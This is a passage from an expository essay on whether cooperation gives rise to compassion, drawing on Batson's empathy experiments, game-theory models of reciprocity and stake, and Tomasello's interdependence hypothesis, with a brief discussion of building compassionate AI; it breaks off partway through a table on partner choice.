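# Cooperation and compassion: whether working together is a starting point for caring about others

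## What cooperation and compassion are, and how one might lead to the other

Cooperation is behaviour by which two or more agents benefit one another. Compassion is a response to another's suffering that includes a wish to relieve it for the sufferer's own sake. Cooperation does not require compassion, since two traders who dislike each other can both profit from a deal. But several theories hold that creatures who work together come to care about one another, over a lifetime or over the course of evolution.

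Suppose Tom breaks his leg, and two neighbours, Ruth and Daniel, each bring him dinner for a month. Ruth wants Tom to owe her a favour because she will need help mending her roof in spring. Daniel wants Tom to eat properly while he can't cook. Tom gets the same dinners from both and may never learn the difference. The difference matters a good deal to the lodger upstairs, who is also laid up but will leave town for good as soon as she can walk, so she won't be there to help with the roof. Ruth has no reason to feed her unless other neighbours are watching and will think better of Ruth for it. Daniel has the same reason to feed her as he had to feed Tom. Infants, the dying and most animals are in the lodger's position, since they have little or nothing to trade.

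### The terms

Ruth's help is strategic cooperation, which she chooses for what it brings her. She is counting on reciprocity, where people help those who have helped or are likely to help in return. Reciprocity is direct when the person who was helped returns the help, and indirect when the return comes from others who have heard about the good deed. Daniel acts from care, which means he wants someone else's welfare for their own sake, and not only as a means to something else. Compassion is care for someone who is suffering, but people can also care about someone who is not, as a grandparent cares about a thriving child.

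In *Compassion*, a review of the psychological research, Goetz, Keltner and Simon-Thomas (2010) define compassion as the feeling that arises on witnessing another's suffering and that motivates a desire to help. They distinguish it from empathy, which they define as the vicarious experience of another's emotion, and from pity, which adds a judgement that the sufferer is one's inferior. Other writers also use "empathy" for understanding what another feels. A person can have empathy in either sense without compassion. A bully may know exactly what hurts, and a bystander who is upset by the sight of pain may walk away. The psychologist C. Daniel Batson, whose experiments dominate research on altruism, instead uses "empathy" for the feelings of sympathy and tenderness that Goetz and colleagues group with compassion.

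A desire to help can be instrumental or ultimate. A desire is instrumental if someone has it because they expect satisfying it to lead to something else they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso, believes the best one is at the bar on Main Street, and so comes to want to go to Main Street. A chain of such desires has to end in an ultimate desire, which is a desire for something for its own sake. Psychological altruism is acting from an ultimate desire for another's welfare. Egoism is the theory that all ultimate desires are self-interested.

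Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, make the same distinction and explain its implications. Daniel can enjoy Tom's thanks, walk home pleased with himself, and still be an altruist, as long as those pleasures are by-products and not his goal. Altruism does not require sacrifice either, since a hug that requires no sacrifice can have a friend's comfort as its ultimate goal. A single motive cannot be both altruistic and egoistic, but a person can have both motives at once and can be wrong about which is at work. An onlooker who sees only the dinners cannot tell which motive Daniel has, so psychologists vary the circumstances until the two motives would lead to different acts.

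### Motives and evolutionary reasons

Biologists use much of the same vocabulary in a different sense. Biological altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's reproductive success and raises another's. It requires no conscious intention to help (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Biological Altruism*). West, Griffin and Gardner's *Social semantics* (2007) defines cooperation as behaviour that benefits a recipient and that natural selection favoured at least partly because of that benefit. Elephants do not cooperate with the beetles that eat their dung, because natural selection did not favour producing dung for its benefit to beetles. The biological sense of cooperation is in one respect wider than the everyday one, because it includes help from which the helper only loses.

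Neither kind of altruism implies the other. An organism without a mind has no desires but can still be biologically altruistic. A mother with an ultimate desire for her child's welfare is a psychological altruist, but caring for the child usually raises her own reproductive success, so biologists would not call her behaviour altruistic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson made this argument in 1998 against the popular idea that Darwin's theory had settled the matter in favour of egoism.

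The evolutionary reason for a behaviour can therefore differ from the individual's motive. West and colleagues give the example of black-headed gulls, which remove broken eggshells from their nests. The gulls are responding to pale, light objects with frilly edges. Natural selection favoured the behaviour because it makes the brood harder for predators overhead to find, but a gull doesn't need to know that. Biologists call an explanation based on survival value "ultimate", a use of the word that is unrelated to ultimate desires. If compassion spread among human ancestors because compassionate individuals got more help in return, it would not follow that a compassionate person today helps in order to get help.

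Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz (2019; also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) think that desires should still be classified partly by their origin. Learning by reward can produce new desires as well as new behaviour. Someone who has gained by wanting others to do well may come to want it for its own sake, but has the desire only because it was rewarded. Piccinini and Schulz call this "non-classical" altruism, because the content of the desire is altruistic but its source is selfish. Much of what a child or a machine might learn from cooperating would be of this kind. It would be good enough for the lodger, provided the desire lasted after the rewards stopped.

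### When helping pays without any care

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the problem that cooperators face. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), police hold two bank robbers in separate cells, and the prosecutor makes both the same offer. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

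*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes the same structure in terms of helping. A helper bears a cost c, and the partner receives a larger benefit b. With c = 1 and b = 3, a player's payoffs are as follows.

| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Player helps** | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| **Player does not help** | b = 3 | 0 |

In a one-shot game, which the two play once and never again, refusing is better in both columns. Repetition changes the sum. Let w be the chance, after each round, that the same two meet again, so that they play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Suppose both follow tit-for-tat, which means helping in the first round and after that copying the partner's last move. Each then earns b − c in every round, or (b − c)/(1 − w) in all. A player who never helps takes b from a tit-for-tat partner once and gets nothing afterwards.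 Tit-for-tat therefore does better against such a partner when (b − c)/(1 − w) is greater than b, which simplifies to

w > c/b.

Steady helping earns more than never helping only if w, the chance of meeting again, exceeds the cost divided by the benefit. With the figures in the table, that threshold is one third. If w is one half, the pair play two rounds on average, and steady helping earns 4 while never helping earns 3. If w is one fifth, steady helping earns 2.5 and never helping still earns 3.

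The rule shows that a population of tit-for-tat players can hold out against players who never help, but it doesn't explain how helping starts where nobody helps. Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly, because one accidental refusal starts a long run of retaliation. A more generous variant, which sometimes helps even after a refusal, recovers better, so behaviour that looks like mercy can be a sound strategy. Nowak's condition for indirect reciprocity has the same form, with the chance of knowing someone's reputation in place of w. For the lodger, w is close to zero, and if nobody is watching, neither condition favours making any sacrifice to help her.

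To add care to the same calculation, suppose a player counts the partner's gain at some fraction a of her own. Helping is then worth ab − c to her, whatever the partner does, so she will help whenever a exceeds c/b. This condition does not include w, so it holds even if she will never see the partner again. A player who does not care about the partner but has a stake in the partner behaves the same way, because she depends on the partner and so bears a share of the partner's gains and losses. A hunter who needs his companion fit for tomorrow's hunt has reason to feed him tonight. An observer may be unable to tell stake from care until the dependence ends, and some theories place the move from cooperation to compassion at this point.

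### The claim that cooperation is a starting point

Gordon Seidoh Worley, who writes about AI safety and epistemology, argues in the February 2025 forum post *We Can Build Compassionate AI* that compassion can develop from cooperation, though the two are different. Worley defines compassion broadly, as caring for others and wanting the best for them, and argues that mammals and birds have a fair amount of it because they evolved to cooperate. Great apes cooperate flexibly and show signs of compassion, though a chimpanzee may show concern and soon afterward kill a monkey. Farming probably prepared people for wider compassion by making ever larger numbers of them cooperate to survive. About 2,500 years ago, religions and philosophies with a universal message began to teach people to care about more than their own interest.

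The post also describes how this works inside a person. Understanding other minds is necessary for compassion but not enough, because one also has to want to be compassionate. Worley thinks this desire starts with innate care for oneself and one's kin, which people extend by thinking of others as if they were themselves. The need to cooperate also encourages compassion. People who cannot get what they want alone learn what it is like to go without, which gives them the experience they need to empathise with suffering.

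Worley expects a highly capable AI to understand human minds better than people do, and so to have a greater capacity for compassion. But its makers could not rely on kinship or the need to cooperate to motivate that compassion, because the AI would have no kin and would not need others as people do. Worley still thinks compassionate AI is possible, since some people already care for all life, but admits to having no method for building it.

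Worley only sketches the argument, and presents the historical part as likely rather than certain. The argument also gives cooperation a smaller role than its best-known line suggests. Compassion starts with kinship, and cooperation is a pressure that acts on it once it exists. The last psychological step is the weakest. Having gone without gives people the knowledge that compassion needs, but something else has to turn that knowledge into a wish to help, since a swindler can use it to pick a victim.

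### Four meanings of "starting point"

Worley's post moves between several timescales, and the claim means something different on each. In evolution, it means that cooperation among ancestors created conditions in which natural selection favoured caring. In a child's growth, it means that the child comes to care about others partly by doing things with them. In history, it means that trade, farming and large societies led people to feel concern for a wider circle of others. In a machine's training, it means that rewarding a system for cooperative behaviour also leaves it with some regard for those it works with.

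A claim can be true in one of these senses and false in another. If caring evolved from cooperation, it might now be innate, and children wouldn't need to practice cooperating to acquire it. Children might also learn to care by cooperating even if the capacity to care first evolved for looking after the young. And a training process might produce flawless cooperation without any caring, even if cooperation led to caring in the evolution of apes.

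The claim also varies in strength. Cooperation might be necessary for compassion, which a single clear case of compassion with no cooperation before it would refute. It might make compassion more likely or extend it further, though other things could do the same. Or it might come earlier but contribute nothing. For example, toddlers could begin to cooperate before they comfort others simply because comforting takes more understanding of other minds. Evidence about which comes first cannot by itself show whether cooperation contributes to compassion. Testing that requires changing how much people cooperate and seeing whether their caring changes too.

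### The rival views

On one view, caring grew out of cooperation. Goetz and colleagues trace a version of this view to the biologist Robert Trivers, who proposed in 1971 that sympathy evolved along with gratitude, anger and guilt because these emotions helped non-relatives keep exchanging help. A second view is that caring came first, in the bond between parents and helpless young, and that cooperation later drew on it or spread it. Goetz and colleagues accept both arguments and add a third, that people preferred compassionate mates, so the two views are compatible as long as neither is treated as the full explanation.

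Others hold that cooperation and compassion are separate dispositions with separate causes, so more of one need not bring more of the other. The most sceptical view is that people always care for others as a way to benefit themselves. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that nobody gives without intending some good to himself, and the biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote more harshly in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed". This view could hold even if Daniel does not want his roof mended. Batson and Shaw, who reject it, list subtler benefits he might be seeking, such as relief from his own distress at the sight of a hungry man, or from the guilt of having done nothing.

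## How to tell caring from strategy

Batson and Shaw use a story about two colleagues to show how hard it is to read motives. Suzie loves music, and one morning she is unusually attentive to Frank, who is plain but well off. Frank wonders whether she has come to like him or is broke and hoping he will take her to a weekend concert. After lunch she finds that her father has sent her two tickets, and she walks past Frank and invites John.

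Frank couldn't tell Suzie's goal from her attention, because she would have behaved the same way with either one. He found out when she could get to the concert without him. People drop an instrumental desire when they find an easier way to get what it was for, or when it no longer helps them get it, but an ultimate desire can't be bypassed this way. So one way to tell strategic cooperation from care is to remove whatever the helper gains by helping and see whether the help continues.

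Ruth brings Tom dinner because she wants help with her roof. To test whether she also cares about him, we could change at least four things. Her brother could mend the roof, so that she no longer needs anything from Tom in return. She could have to leave the dinners anonymously, so that nobody can admire her for it. Tom could be about to emigrate, which would end their future dealings. Or his injury could be so bad that he will never be able to repay anyone. Each change removes one strategic reason to help and may leave others. For example, a helper who wants the neighbours' good opinion still has a reason to help Tom when he is about to emigrate. If Ruth has a stake in Tom, say because they run a shop together, that has to end too. Researchers can make similar changes for children, apes and AI models, whose own accounts of their motives are missing or hard to trust.

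### A worked example

Suppose making a dinner lowers the cook's welfare by 1 and raises the eater's by 3, and that after each exchange of favours the chance of another is 0.8. Ruth helps as long as she gains by it, and Tom returns every favour. She helps because 0.8 is above the threshold of one third (the cook's loss divided by the eater's gain). Over an expected five rounds she gains 2 a round, or 10 in all, whereas taking Tom's help once and giving nothing would bring her 3. Daniel gives Tom's welfare half the weight of his own, so he values Tom's gain of 3 at 1.5. That is more than the 1 he loses, so he helps too.

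Nobody could tell the two apart from their dinners, however many they cooked. Then both learn that the next round is the last.

| | Chance of another round is 0.8 | Known last round |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth (reciprocator)** | Helps, because 0.8 > 1/3 | Stops, because 0 < 1/3 |
| **Daniel (carer)** | Helps, because 1.5 > 1 | Helps, because 1.5 > 1 |

If Ruth knows well in advance which round is the last, she may stop sooner. If Tom reasons as she does, he will refuse in the last round whatever she has done, so helping him in the round before earns her nothing, and the same goes for the round before that. But if Ruth returned favours out of habit, as tit-for-tat does, she would bring dinner in the last round because Tom had helped in the one before, and she would pass the test without caring about him. Daniel could fail the test even if he cared a little about Tom. If he gave Tom's welfare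 a quarter of the weight of his own, the dinner would be worth 0.75 to him, so he would give up 0.5 to bring it but not 1.

Suppose instead that Tom loses his appetite and a dinner is now worth only 1.5 to him, while his favours are still worth 3 to Ruth. This time Daniel stops cooking, because he values the dinner at only 0.75. Ruth carries on, because Tom will still owe her for it. Help that continues when it no longer does the recipient much good is a sign of strategy.

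In laboratory experiments reported in *Cooperation without Reputation*, the economists Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) compared one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with ones that had a fixed number of rounds, to find out whether reputation building or altruism better explains why people cooperate. A one-shot game has no later round in which a player could benefit from a good reputation. But cooperating in one doesn't prove that a player cares about the partner. Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that cooperation doesn't reveal a player's motives when both players gain equally from it. Someone who cooperates there may want the partner to gain, or may just want a larger total or an even split.

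### Giving people an easy way out

Someone who helps in the last round of a game, when no one is watching, may still want something for herself. Watching a person suffer is unpleasant, and helping is one way to end that discomfort. *Why help others?*, a review, notes that Charles Darwin thought people relieve others' suffering to relieve their own painful feelings.

Batson's answer depends on separating two feelings. Personal distress is being alarmed or upset at the sight of suffering. Empathic concern, which Batson often just calls empathy, is sympathy and tenderness toward the person suffering. According to Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis, empathic concern produces a desire for that person's welfare as an end in itself. The two feelings usually lead to the same act, but they should lead to different acts when the onlooker can easily leave, because leaving ends the onlooker's distress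 but does nothing for the victim.

*Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* describes one of the experiments that Batson and colleagues built on this difference. Women watched on a monitor as Elaine, a fictional young woman, seemed to receive electric shocks and react badly to them. To arouse empathic concern, the experimenters told some participants that Elaine's values and interests were very like their own. They told others that hers were very different. All participants could offer to take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place. If they didn't, half would have to keep watching and half could go home.

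If people help only to end their own distress, an easy exit should reduce helping in both groups. It reduced helping only among the women who thought Elaine was unlike them. Those who thought she was similar were as willing to take the shocks when they could easily leave as when they could not. By 1991 researchers had run more than half a dozen experiments of this design, and in some they measured how participants felt. Batson and Shaw report that an easy exit reduced helping only among people who felt mainly distress.

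These results are strong evidence against the simplest version of Darwin's idea, but weaker evidence against a version in which the distress lasts. A woman who feels for Elaine may expect that if she goes home without helping, she will be upset about her all evening or feel guilty.

### Cooperating with someone who has already defected

Batson also studied empathic concern in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. In *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma*, Batson and Moran (1999) had 60 undergraduate women play a one-shot game and aroused empathy for the other player in some of them. They presented the game either as a social exchange or as a business transaction. The empathy group cooperated significantly more under both descriptions. The business description lowered cooperation only among the women in whom empathy had not been aroused.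 Batson and Moran suggest that people exempt themselves from morality in business, and that the exemption doesn't apply to empathic concern, which is a separate motive.

A woman who cooperated in that game might have hoped that the other player would cooperate too. Batson and Ahmad (2001), in *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma II*, ruled this out by telling 60 undergraduate women, before they chose, that the other player had already defected. Cooperating could then only lower their own payoff. Even so, 45% of the women in whom the experimenters had aroused empathy cooperated, compared with 5% of the others.

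This experiment closely resembles Daniel's last round. The other player would never return the favour, and fairness was no reason to help someone who had just refused to cooperate. Because the experimenters aroused the empathy, the difference can't come from kinder people having had more of it to begin with. But more than half of the empathy group defected, and 60 players is a small sample. The women who cooperated may also have wanted to avoid feeling heartless.

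Other experiments found much weaker effects of empathy. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity in a Monetarily Incentivized Dictator Game* used a common perspective-taking exercise to induce empathy and found no effect on generosity. The game is in one way a cleaner test of generosity than the prisoner's dilemma, in which players may also be aiming at mutual cooperation. *Can Empathy Promote Cooperation when Status and Money Matter?* reports four experiments in which players chose how much to contribute to a shared fund. Empathy raised contributions very little, and the players' status and the money at stake mattered more. Sautter asked people how empathetic they were before they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The more empathetic players did not cooperate more overall,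 but became either very cooperative or very uncooperative depending on their conditioning.

Batson's hypothesis is about people in need, and a stranger waiting for a share of an experimenter's money may not arouse much empathic concern. That would explain the weak results even if the hypothesis is correct. It would also mean that empathic concern explains little of the cooperation between people who are doing reasonably well.

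### The egoist's other explanations

Ruling out one selfish motive for helping doesn't refute egoism, because a helper can benefit in so many ways. Even a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades may be trying to escape the guilt of letting them die, or hoping for their admiration or a reward in the next life. Bernard Mandeville argued in the eighteenth century that someone who saves a baby from falling into a fire is only sparing himself the pain of watching it fall. Egoism is also the simpler theory, because it needs only one kind of ultimate desire, while its rivals need two. If every case of helping has a possible selfish explanation and only some have a possible altruistic one, it seems reasonable to prefer the selfish explanation, since it covers them all.

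Batson and Shaw reply that the argument from simplicity fails if there is a single clear case of altruism, and they review more than 20 experiments that looked for one. Several tested whether people help because they fear blame. In 1986, Fultz and colleagues gave women a chance to help a lonely student and led some to believe that nobody would ever know if they refused. Those who felt empathy still helped more than those who did not.

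Guilt was harder to remove, since people can still feel it after they leave. Batson and colleagues showed participants a form on which either five or two of the seven people already asked had agreed to help. When only two had agreed, participants had a good excuse to refuse. Those with little empathy helped less in that case, but those with more empathy did not take the excuse. In another study, participants could take shocks in a victim's place only if they first passed a test. Someone who only wanted to feel blameless could volunteer and then not try very hard, particularly if most people failed the test anyway. People with little empathy did worse when the test was harder to pass, while people with more empathy did better.

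When participants with high empathy learned that the victim had escaped the shocks by chance, their mood improved as it did when they had helped. If they had wanted to feel proud of helping, they should have been disappointed that the problem was solved without them. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, Batson also mentions experiments by Mark Sibicky and colleagues in which helping brought a short-term benefit but risked harm later. Participants who felt empathic concern helped less, though someone who wanted to enjoy being a helper would have had no reason to hold back.

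A subtler possibility is that people help because they look forward to sharing the other person's relief. To test this, Batson and colleagues offered participants a second interview with a person in need, after telling them that the chance of a big improvement by then was 20%, 50% or 80%. People hoping to share her relief should have been most eager to hear from her when improvement was likely. Participants with high empathy were more interested than the others overall, but their interest did not rise with the chance of improvement.

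The dispute over sadness ended less clearly. The psychologist Robert Cialdini argued that empathy makes people sad and that they help others in order to cheer themselves up. If so, they should help less when they expect something else to improve their mood. Batson and colleagues found in two studies that people did not help less. Schaller and Cialdini claimed the opposite, based on a similar experiment, but admitted that their evidence was weak. Batson and Shaw thought the sadness explanation was probably wrong but conceded that they might be mistaken.

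Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997), in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, object to ruling out selfish motives one at a time. An experiment that rules out guilt may leave sadness as a possible motive, and one that rules out sadness may use a situation where people feel guilty. Batson's experiments could therefore rule out each selfish motive separately without refuting egoism. Batson partly agrees. He calls any conclusion from the method provisional, since nobody can be certain of having thought of every alternative. But each new kind of experiment makes it harder to find an unexamined selfish motive that would explain all the results. The difficulty of ruling out every selfish motive is one reason some philosophers look to evolution for an argument against egoism.

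### Whether helping another can be helping oneself

Cialdini and colleagues also suggest their own alternative, that people who take another's perspective, or feel close to them, come to see part of themselves in that person. They call this feeling "oneness". If helpers see themselves in the people they help, their help is not selfless, however little they get in return.

The researchers tested this in three studies with 90, 74 and 263 students. In the first, each student thought of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and imagined that this person had just been evicted. The students chose how much they would help, from doing nothing to offering a rent-free home. They also rated their empathic concern, distress and sadness. The researchers measured oneness in two ways. Students chose the pair of circles whose overlap best matched the relationship, from a series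 of increasingly overlapping pairs, and rated how far they would use "we" to describe themselves and the other person.

Oneness predicted helping better than empathic concern did, with a correlation of 0.76 compared with 0.45. Once the researchers took oneness into account, empathic concern predicted almost nothing more. It uniquely explained less than half a percent of the variation in helping, compared with 30% for oneness. The same pattern appeared in the other studies, where the needs ranged from finding a telephone to looking after orphaned children. It also held among students who had imagined a near stranger.

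The objection applies to the Elaine experiment, in which participants who thought Elaine was like them may have felt at one with her as well as sorry for her. But the three studies have weaknesses too. The students only imagined helping, so they gave up nothing. Cialdini and colleagues reply that their other results match those of experiments in which people could really help. The analysis also relies on correlations between ratings, which cannot show that oneness causes helping. People may say "we" about someone because they already care about them, and there were signs in the third study that oneness and concern influence each other.

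Batson had earlier doubted that people ever really merge themselves with others, except perhaps in mystical states, though he agreed that altruism and egoism would be impossible to separate if they did. A 2005 experiment he describes gives a further reason for doubt. Undergraduate women read about Kayla, who was recovering from a badly broken leg with a volunteer's help. Depending on the version, Kayla was a fellow student, a three-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy. The women rated the student as most similar to themselves but felt the least concern for her, at 4.25 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy.

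If concern came from seeing oneself in the victim, we would expect the student to arouse the most concern. But the women rated similarity, which is not the same as oneness. A mother may feel at one with a baby who is very different from her. The experiment also measured concern, not helping, and Cialdini and colleagues claim that oneness is what produces helping. An experiment that raised concern without raising oneness, or the reverse, would be a more direct test.

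The primatologist Frans de Waal, replying to Batson, suggested that the distinction matters less than either side supposes, because empathy makes another's situation partly one's own. Batson answered that people can feel for someone without feeling as that person does, as they do for an unconscious accident victim. Cialdini and colleagues agree that people don't confuse their own bodies with someone else's. A woman who offers to take Elaine's shocks knows that she will be the one to feel them, so they call such help "nonaltruistic" rather than egoistic. Their description is close to Worley's account of compassion growing out of care for oneself. Whether this is called compassion or enlarged self-interest, it could lead someone to bring the lodger upstairs her dinner only if they felt at one with her.

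### When compassion works against cooperation

Caring about the other player is a reason to cooperate in a two-person game, but it may discourage cooperation in a larger group. Batson and Ahmad (2009), in *Empathy-induced altruism*, report research showing that empathic concern can threaten the collective good, sometimes more than self-interest does.

Suppose Ruth, Daniel, Tom and the lodger each have £10 and can pay into a heating fund that doubles whatever it receives and divides it equally. If all four pay in everything, each ends up with £20. Now suppose Daniel thinks only of Tom, who has a broken leg. Each pound Daniel pays into the fund gives Tom only 50p, so he gives Tom all £10 directly. If the other three still pay in everything, the fund pays out £15 each and Tom has £25. Ruth and the lodger are each £5 worse off, as they would have been if Daniel had kept his money. They could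 shame him for keeping it, but it is harder to complain that he gave it to an injured neighbour.

Caring can also conflict with fairness. Batson distinguishes altruism from the wish to benefit a group and the wish to uphold a principle such as justice. A person can have all three motives, and they can lead to different acts. If Daniel were supposed to drive patients to hospital in order of need, he might move Tom up the list because he had sat with him every evening for a month and knew only the names of the others.

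## The view that evolution built caring out of cooperation

If people care about one another's welfare for its own sake, as Batson's experiments suggest, natural selection must have favoured, or at least failed to remove, a motive that sometimes leaves people worse off. One group of theories explains this by the advantages of working together. According to some of these theories, early humans depended on their partners for food, so they had good reason to look after them. According to others, people who care about their friends attract better friends to exchange favours with. Both kinds of theory have to explain why selection would produce caring when a better sense of self-interest might have been enough.

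### Having a stake in someone

The biologist Gilbert Roberts stated the condition for the first route in 2005. Helping a partner pays when

sB > C.

C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the partner, and s is the helper's stake, the share of the partner's benefit that comes back to her. Biologists measure costs and benefits in reproductive success. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, where relatedness takes the place of s.

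Suppose a hunter's companion breaks his ankle. Feeding him until he recovers takes 1 unit from her and gives him 3. If nobody else nearby can hunt with her, her stake in him might be 0.5, so feeding him brings her 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, more than she gives up. If the camp is full of capable hunters looking for a partner, her stake might be only 0.1, and feeding him brings her 0.3. She then does better to let him go hungry and hunt with someone else. *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello, Melis and colleagues, 2012) gives an admittedly fanciful case in which a partner's survival would lead to my having 1.3 more offspring, so I gain by giving up 1.2 to save her.

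This differs from reciprocity because the companion doesn't have to give anything back, or even know who left the food for him. She needs him only to hunt with her again, which he will do because he wants to eat. Similarly, an animal that rests in a tree's shade benefits if the tree survives, though the tree can't know it has been helped.

The condition also closely resembles the one for care, ab > c, with the stake replacing the weight that a carer gives to another's gain. If the hunter cared about her companion exactly as much as she had a stake in him, she would help him in exactly the cases where helping served her reproductive interests, without having to think about those interests. Caring could therefore plausibly have begun with dependence, but the formula only specifies when helping serves those interests, and a hunter who felt nothing for her companion could follow it just as well.

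### From hunting together to living by norms

Tomasello and colleagues use Roberts's condition in their interdependence hypothesis, a two-step history of human cooperation. They think the prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of how our ancestors lived, and they prefer the stag hunt. In that game, two hunters are chasing hares when they see a stag that neither can catch alone. Each must give up the hares to go after the stag, and each does best if both go. Neither is tempted to defect, because a defector gets no stag.

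Even in the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner can have a reason to want the other free if they need each other enough. Tomasello and colleagues imagine two thieves who can get food only by stealing together, because one can only pick locks and the other can only crack safes. Neither wants to go free while the other stays in jail, because he would starve without his partner.

On this account, the first step began about two million years ago, when a cooler and drier climate opened up the landscape and brought early humans into competition with ground-living monkeys for plants. Large carcasses were another source of food, but it took several people to hold off other carnivores. Those who tolerated others at the carcass did well, while those who tried to keep all the meat risked being driven away. Later, perhaps with *Homo heidelbergensis* some 800,000 years ago, scavenging gave way to active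 hunting and gathering in small parties. By then, people could not survive without foraging together. In a 2018 Scientific American article, *The Origins of Human Morality*, Michael Tomasello put the change later, at about 400,000 years ago.

Concern for the partner begins in the first step. During a hunt, a hunter benefits from helping a partner who has broken his spear, because both will go hungry if the partner can't use it. Among the Ache, a foraging people, hunters lend each other weapons, clear trails and carry one another's children. Once people need partners every day, they also benefit from helping them between hunts, since someone who starves or dies this week can't hunt next week. Tomasello says in the Scientific American article that people selected as partners in this way came to feel sympathy for their current and possible future partners.

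Partner choice strengthened the effect. People avoided those who had hogged the meat or hung back from danger, so anyone with a bad reputation risked going without food. Tomasello and colleagues add that the traits passed on depend on which partners individuals help. When animals help good alarm callers, selection favours sharp senses and loud voices, whereas when humans helped good collaborators, it favoured a tendency to share, coordinate and help others.

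Proponents of this account admit that although dependence makes helping worth more to each of us, it doesn't determine who will help. If three of us need the injured hunter, I would rather one of the others fed him. The proponents reply, following the biologist Amotz Zahavi, that the same problem arises among relatives. I may want my brother to survive and still hope that my sister will be the one to help him.

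The second step came when groups grew larger and began to compete with each other. People now had to work with near strangers, and they picked out trustworthy ones by how they spoke, cooked and fished. Their reactions to bad partners became norms that applied to everyone, and people enforced these norms on themselves through guilt and shame. Members of a society under threat from its neighbours depended on each other as members of a hunting party do, so they had reason to help anyone in their society, including people they had never met, but not outsiders.

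People's stake in any one person must have shrunk as the group grew. Losing one of three hunters may end the hunt, but losing a stranger hardly affects a society of a thousand. Tomasello and colleagues say that each individual was less needed in a larger group, which is why free riding became a problem. Concern for strangers in the second step therefore has to rest mostly on norms and group loyalty. A norm may teach people to care, but it may also lead them to help because they fear what others will say.

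Also, much of what the 2018 article derives from joint foraging is fairness rather than compassion. In its account, partners came to see each other as equally deserving of the spoils and free riders as deserving none. Compassion for a starving man doesn't depend on whether he did his share of the hunting.

### How much did early humans depend on each other?

*Current Anthropology* printed three comments with the 2012 paper. All were friendly, but each raised a doubt about how much early humans depended on each other, or for what.

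Ian Gilby, who studies wild chimpanzees, objected to comparing their monkey hunts to a stag hunt. A chimpanzee who joins a hunt gives up very little, since the fruit will still be there if the hunt fails. At one site in Uganda, chimpanzees hunt more when good fruit is available. Gilby thinks each male hunts for himself and incidentally makes hunting easier for the others. Kristen Hawkes made a similar point about humans. Some present-day foragers in Africa hunt big game alone, and a scavenged carcass often offers only marrow and brains, which don't have to be caught. Hawkes also pointed out that children want to do things with others long before they could forage, which suggests to her that this desire evolved because mothers needed help raising children.

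Kim Sterelny accepted the core of the theory but thought it underestimated free riding. Even in a small team where everyone is needed, hunters are tempted to let someone else stand closest to the leopard. With no one to spare, one mistake or failure of nerve can also ruin the hunt. Extra hunters make success more reliable but give each hunter a chance to slack. Sterelny thought people must have punished slackers almost from the start, and that doing so was risky in societies with high rates of violence. He also thought group loyalty grew before large groups did, which would reverse the order of events in the theory's second step.

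In their reply, Tomasello and colleagues said that they meant the stag hunt as a metaphor for any joint effort that brings greater rewards than acting alone but requires some sacrifice, such as of energy, safety or time for courtship. They cited whale hunters in Lamalera, Indonesia, who get more food by hunting whales together than by fishing alone, but at greater risk. They argued that solitary hunting today reflects the spread of spears and bows in the last 40,000 years. They accepted that shared child-rearing may have shaped human emotions, but doubted that it could explain how people came to form joint goals and swap roles. On timing, they cited estimates based on brain size that groups were already growing between 400,000 and 150,000 years ago.

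The reply about metaphor supports the account of coordination more than the account of caring. On the wider definition, almost any joint effort counts as a stag hunt, even a brief one with a partner who is easily replaced. But a joint effort produces much concern only if it leaves people dependent on particular partners for a long time. The concession about child-rearing also matters, because the disagreement with Hawkes is then mainly about the origins of shared thinking and doesn't settle where the feelings came from.

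### Choosing partners and needing them

Sterelny's spare hunters raise a further difficulty. If a team has people to spare, each member is easier to replace, so the others have less of a stake in keeping him alive. Partner choice in general raises the same problem, because Tomasello and colleagues rely on people being able to drop a bad partner but unable to do without a good one.

Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, shows mathematically how these two pressures compete. As in Nowak's repeated game, two partners exchange favours, and the relationship is worth (b − c)/(1 − w) to each of them. One partner is in danger of becoming unavailable through death, injury, bankruptcy or a move elsewhere. The other can pay a cost, a, to raise the chance that he stays by an amount Δw. If he does go, there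 is a chance f of replacing him with someone just as good. When nobody will ever know about the help, it pays if

(1 − f) × Δw × (b − c)/(1 − w) > a.

Ruth and Tom's exchange of dinners and favours was worth 10 to Ruth when the chance of another round was 0.8. Suppose Tom is behind with his rent and may have to leave town. Ruth can secretly pay some of it at a cost of 1, which raises the chance that he stays from 0.8 to 0.95. If she has no prospect of another partner, the gift is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to her, which is more than it costs. If she has an even chance of finding someone else, it is worth only 0.75, so she loses by giving it.

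The second row of the table shows what Ruth gains if Tom and his possible replacement both see whether she helps and would stop cooperating with her if she refused.

| Ruth's gain, before the cost of 1 | No replacement | 50% chance of one | 90% chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secret help** | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
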